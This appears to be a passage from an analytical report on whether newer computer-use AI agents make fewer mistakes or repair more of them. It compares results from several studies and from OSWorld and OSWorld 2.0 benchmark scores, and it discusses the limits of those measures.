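$$\ln\frac{1.05}{0.35} = \ln\frac{1.93}{1.01} + \ln\frac{0.544}{0.341}, \qquad 1.12 \approx 0.65 + 0.47.$$

About 58% of the fall came from fewer mistakes and 42% from more repairs. If mistakes are independent, sampling error alone means the first share could be anywhere from about 48% to 68%, so an even split is possible.

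About 73% of Kimi K2.5's advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes from making fewer mistakes, and 27% comes from repairing more. Kimi K2.5 repairs a smaller share of its mistakes than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but leaves slightly fewer unrepaired per run, because it makes fewer.

Comparing the models on shared tasks controls for one model having made its mistakes on easier tasks than another. The two Claude models' repair rates hardly change, and the gap between them stays at about 20 points. Kimi K2.5's lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet shrinks from 15 points to 9, so part of its higher repair rate probably came from easier tasks.

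The newer models did not repair everything the older one could and more. Duan and colleagues examined the tasks on which at least one of the three models had repaired all its mistakes. Only one model had done so on 53% of these tasks, and all three had on 8%. Repairs didn't get faster either, as the median was two steps for each model.

The 58% figure is rough. Duan and colleagues dropped runs with incomplete or inconsistent annotations, which removed 56 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 360 runs but only 21 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. If runs with more mistakes were harder to annotate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more mistakes per run than the table suggests. The counts are also per run, so a model that finishes in fewer steps has fewer chances to make mistakes.

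The annotators also counted a mistake that came back after a repair as a new mistake, but counted a string of failed attempts as a single mistake. An agent that repeatedly makes and repairs mistakes therefore gets a higher mistake count and a higher repair rate than one that gets stuck once.

The shared-task check compares the models on the same tasks but not on the same mistakes, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 may repair more because the mistakes it still makes are easier to fix. Giving both models the same mistake avoids this problem.

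### The same mistakes given to older and newer models

Lim and colleagues made this comparison with AndroidFlux, a phone test in which agents take over just after another run's first error. The table gives results in per cent for four pairs of older and newer models from three families. The clean-start and error columns cover the same tasks.

| Older → newer | Clean start, 80 cases | At the error, 80 cases | Clean start, 312 cases | At the error, 312 cases |
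|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 3.0 → 3.8 | 40.0 → 51.25 | 27.5 → 53.75 | 46.2 → 58.7 | 39.7 → 61.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B → GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 46.25 → 56.25 | 30.0 → 40.0 | 56.7 → 62.5 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| GUI-Owl-32B → GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 53.75 → 56.25 | 26.25 → 32.5 | 60.6 → 62.5 | 28.2 → 36.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 17.5 → 45.0 | 31.25 → 32.5 | 23.1 → 50.0 | 33.7 → 37.8 |

Gemini Flash seems to provide the strongest evidence that recovery has improved faster than first-attempt success. On the human-verified cases, its success rate from the error checkpoint nearly doubled, while its clean-start success rate rose by 11 percentage points.

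Much of that lead depends on the choice of baseline. Flash 3.0 completed 27.5% of the cases with reasoning on but 41.25% with reasoning off. If the higher score is the baseline, recovery improved by 12.5 points, about as much as clean-start success did. Lim and colleagues' main results use reasoning for both Gemini models, and they did not publish a clean-start score for Flash 3.0 without it.

Flash 3.0 also did unexpectedly poorly in another condition, in which agents took control five steps before the error. In 44 of those 65 cases, the error came too early for that, so the agent began the task from the start. At its usual clean-start rate, Flash 3.0 would have completed about 18 of those 44, but it completed only 5 of all 65. Something other than recovery evidently lowered its performance, perhaps at the error checkpoint too.

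A better measure of recovery is how much an error lowers an agent's success, comparing attempts that start one step before the error with attempts that start just after it. On the 312 cases, Flash 3.0 scored less than two points lower when it started after the error, and Flash 3.8 scored three points higher. Neither model lost much, so the higher scores mostly reflect a better ability to pick up a half-finished task.

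The clearest improvement in recovery is in the smaller GUI-Owl models. GUI-Owl-7B completed 40.4% of the 312 cases when started one step before the error and 27.2% when started just after it, a loss of 13 points. The newer GUI-Owl-1.5-8B completed 49.7% and 44.2%, a loss of 5 points. On the 65 human-verified cases that Lim and colleagues could replay, the loss also shrank, from 11 cases to 7, but that change is within the usual variation between runs.

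The Qwen pair shows the opposite pattern, with a gain of 27.5 points from a clean start and about one point from the error. Here the older model's clean-start score is suspect. Lim and colleagues measured 27.6% for Qwen3.6-27B on AndroidWorld in their containers, while Qwen's developers report 70.3%. The developers report 81.9% for the newer model, which implies a gain of only 11.6 points. Even so, recovery barely changed on the human-verified cases and rose by only four points on the larger set.

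Recovery and clean-start success are more steadily related across agents than across generations. Among the 32 agents with both scores on the human-verified cases, success from a clean start and success from the error correlate at about 0.8. On average, an agent that scores 10 points higher from a clean start scores about five points higher from the error. Lim and colleagues call the relationship partial, which is fair for individual agents, but most of the variation in recovery is associated with general skill.

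The software around the model can matter more than the model's generation. The MobileRun framework raised Flash 3.0's clean-start success from 40.0% to 78.75% and raised recovery by almost the same amount. On the larger set, replacing Flash 3.0 with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro inside MobileRun raised recovery only from 67.0% to 68.9%. Without the framework, the two models were almost 19 points apart.

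### Strong agents that miss their own mistakes

Hu and colleagues found a much weaker link between the two abilities in long office tasks. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the short source tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes it inherited from its own failed runs, a smaller share than the far weaker OpenCUA-72B noticed.

This is compatible with the higher repair rates that Duan and colleagues found in newer models, because the mistakes left in a strong agent's failed runs are mostly subtle. Suppose an older agent makes 15 obvious mistakes and 5 subtle ones, and repairs 9 of the obvious ones. Its repair rate is 45%, and its failed runs still contain 6 obvious mistakes that it might notice on a second look. A newer agent makes 5 obvious mistakes and 5 subtle ones, and repairs all the obvious ones. Its repair rate is 50%, but only subtle mistakes remain in its failed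 runs. The newer agent recovers better but would probably score lower on awareness.

In this example the newer agent has made no progress on hidden mistakes, and that may be true of real agents too. Duan and colleagues found that most repaired mistakes were fixed within a few steps. An agent can get much better at these quick repairs and still never go back to check whether it opened the right year's tax return.

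Hu and colleagues' clean-start results suggest that strong agents still have trouble when the evidence is spread out. Their six agents completed 28.3% of long-horizon tasks, the lowest rate among nine categories, and 35.4% of tasks with contradictory information, the second lowest. Kimi-K3 completed only 27% of the long-horizon tasks. An agent can fail such a task without making a repairable mistake, so these scores are only indirect evidence about recovery.

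None of the six agents is an earlier or later version of another, apart from the model that Hu and colleagues trained themselves. Their data therefore show that a strong agent can be poor at noticing its own mistakes, but not how agents have changed over time.

### Scores on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

Researchers have measured success from a clean start for much longer than they have measured recovery. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* reported that the best model at the time completed 12.2% of the benchmark's tasks, while people completed 72.4%. Anthropic's first computer-use model reached 14.9% in October 2024, and OpenAI's reached 38.1% in January 2025.

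Later results come from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 66.3% in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 at 75% in May. By June, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5%, and R&D World (2026) put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 85.4%. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* showed Claude Fable 5 leading the single models with 86.0% and the best complete agent system at 90.2%.

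There is little room left for improvement on that test. Dong and colleagues found that 10 of 57 OSWorld failures were graded wrongly. If the same share holds for Claude Fable 5, about 2.5 of its 14 missing points were for tasks it had completed.

OSWorld 2.0 leaves more room for improvement and has two scores. Epoch AI defines full completion as the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average share of checkpoints passed per task. The table gives both in per cent. The runs had a limit of 500 steps, which was presumably also the default where the publisher doesn't state a limit.

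| Model and publisher | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, benchmark's designers, June 2026 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, public leaderboard, best run | 44.3 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, public leaderboard, second run | 31.4 | 68.3 |
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic, August tasks | 36.1 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic, August tasks | 39.6 | 75.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, August tasks | 41.7 | 77.9 |

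The full-completion rate more than doubled between June and September, when Hu and colleagues looked up the best result. That result still led the public *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard on 5 December.

How much of the increase is real progress is less certain. The leaderboard's two results for Claude Opus 5 differ by 13 points in full completion, although both used the same effort setting and the same way of batching actions. Steel.dev, a benchmark-tracking site, warns that the June and August releases of the test differ in both tasks and grading. Vellum, an AI software company, likewise warns that Anthropic's three August results can be compared with one another but not with earlier scores. Within those three results, full completion rose 5.6 points from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

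The two scores can also rank agents differently. At one effort setting on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 has a partial score of 68.9% and completes 36.9% of tasks in full. At the next higher setting, its partial score rises to 73.1% but its full completion falls to 33.3%. Simular's agent Sai has a higher partial score than Claude Opus 5 at the lower of these settings, at 73.0%, but completes fewer tasks in full, at 28.25%.

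On 5 December 2026, the leaderboard had no OSWorld 2.0 result for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The nearest result from OpenAI is for an earlier model, whose announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6%, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev notes that OpenAI ran only the offline part of the August tasks, under simulated delays, so these figures don't belong in the table.

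The two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, passed 47.5% and 46.9% of the tasks in the current version of Agents' Last Exam, a test built from about 1,500 professional workflows. But *OSWorld 2.0* reports that only 34% of the public tasks name graphical software as the main tool, so the scores reflect general office ability more than skill with graphical interfaces. In September the best agent had completed 34.2% of tasks in full, with a partial score of 59.3%. The current version may have different tasks, so the rise to 47.5% is not a clean measure of progress.

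### Why these scores don't reveal recovery

OSWorld 2.0 awards points for the final state of the computer, so an agent that enters a wrong figure, notices and corrects it passes the same checkpoint as one that enters the right figure at once.

By the earlier arithmetic, if a task takes 318 steps, a rise in full completion from 20.6% to 44.3% means that the rate of unrepaired mistakes fell from about 0.50% per step to 0.26%. An agent that initially repaired half its mistakes could achieve this by making half as many, by making just as many and repairing 74% of them, or by some combination of the two.

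The 58:42 split from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't enough to determine which mixture is right. Those models worked on tasks of about 30 steps, where most repaired mistakes became visible quickly. A larger share of mistakes probably stays hidden on OSWorld 2.0, and both models are several generations behind Claude Opus 5.

The gap between full and partial scores doesn't measure recovery. Claude Opus 5's best run passed 77.7% of checkpoints on average but finished only 44.3% of tasks. An agent may miss a checkpoint because it didn't repair a mistake, or because it never started the work, such as responding to an email that arrived halfway through the task. OSWorld 2.0 lists missed information of this kind among the main reasons for failure, along with dropped instructions and guessing instead of asking the user.

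Changes in scoring can also look like changes in ability, even when an agent is no better at recovering from mistakes. GPT 5.5 had an official score of 45.1% on MyPCBench, the set of short office tasks. Hu and colleagues gave it 85.0%, using a judge that reads terminal output as well as screenshots and counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

OSWorld 2.0 sorts the agents' activity during its runs into 15 categories and finds that recovery and repair together took up less than 7% of it for every model. Claude Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and roughly 3% on repair. The paper concludes that agents devote almost no effort to fixing their own mistakes and that more self-checking should bring large gains.

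That reading may be right, but 5% of a 318-step run is about 16 steps, enough for eight repairs at the two steps a typical repair took in Duan and colleagues' runs. Agents may use few steps for repair because most repairs are short, they notice few mistakes, or they make few.

Comparing models doesn't show whether recovery has improved. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share of its steps on correction and completed 4.6% of tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent a smaller share and completed 13.9% to 18.2%. A weak agent has more mistakes to correct, so a rising share of steps spent on correction could mean that an agent has become better at recovery or that it is making more mistakes.
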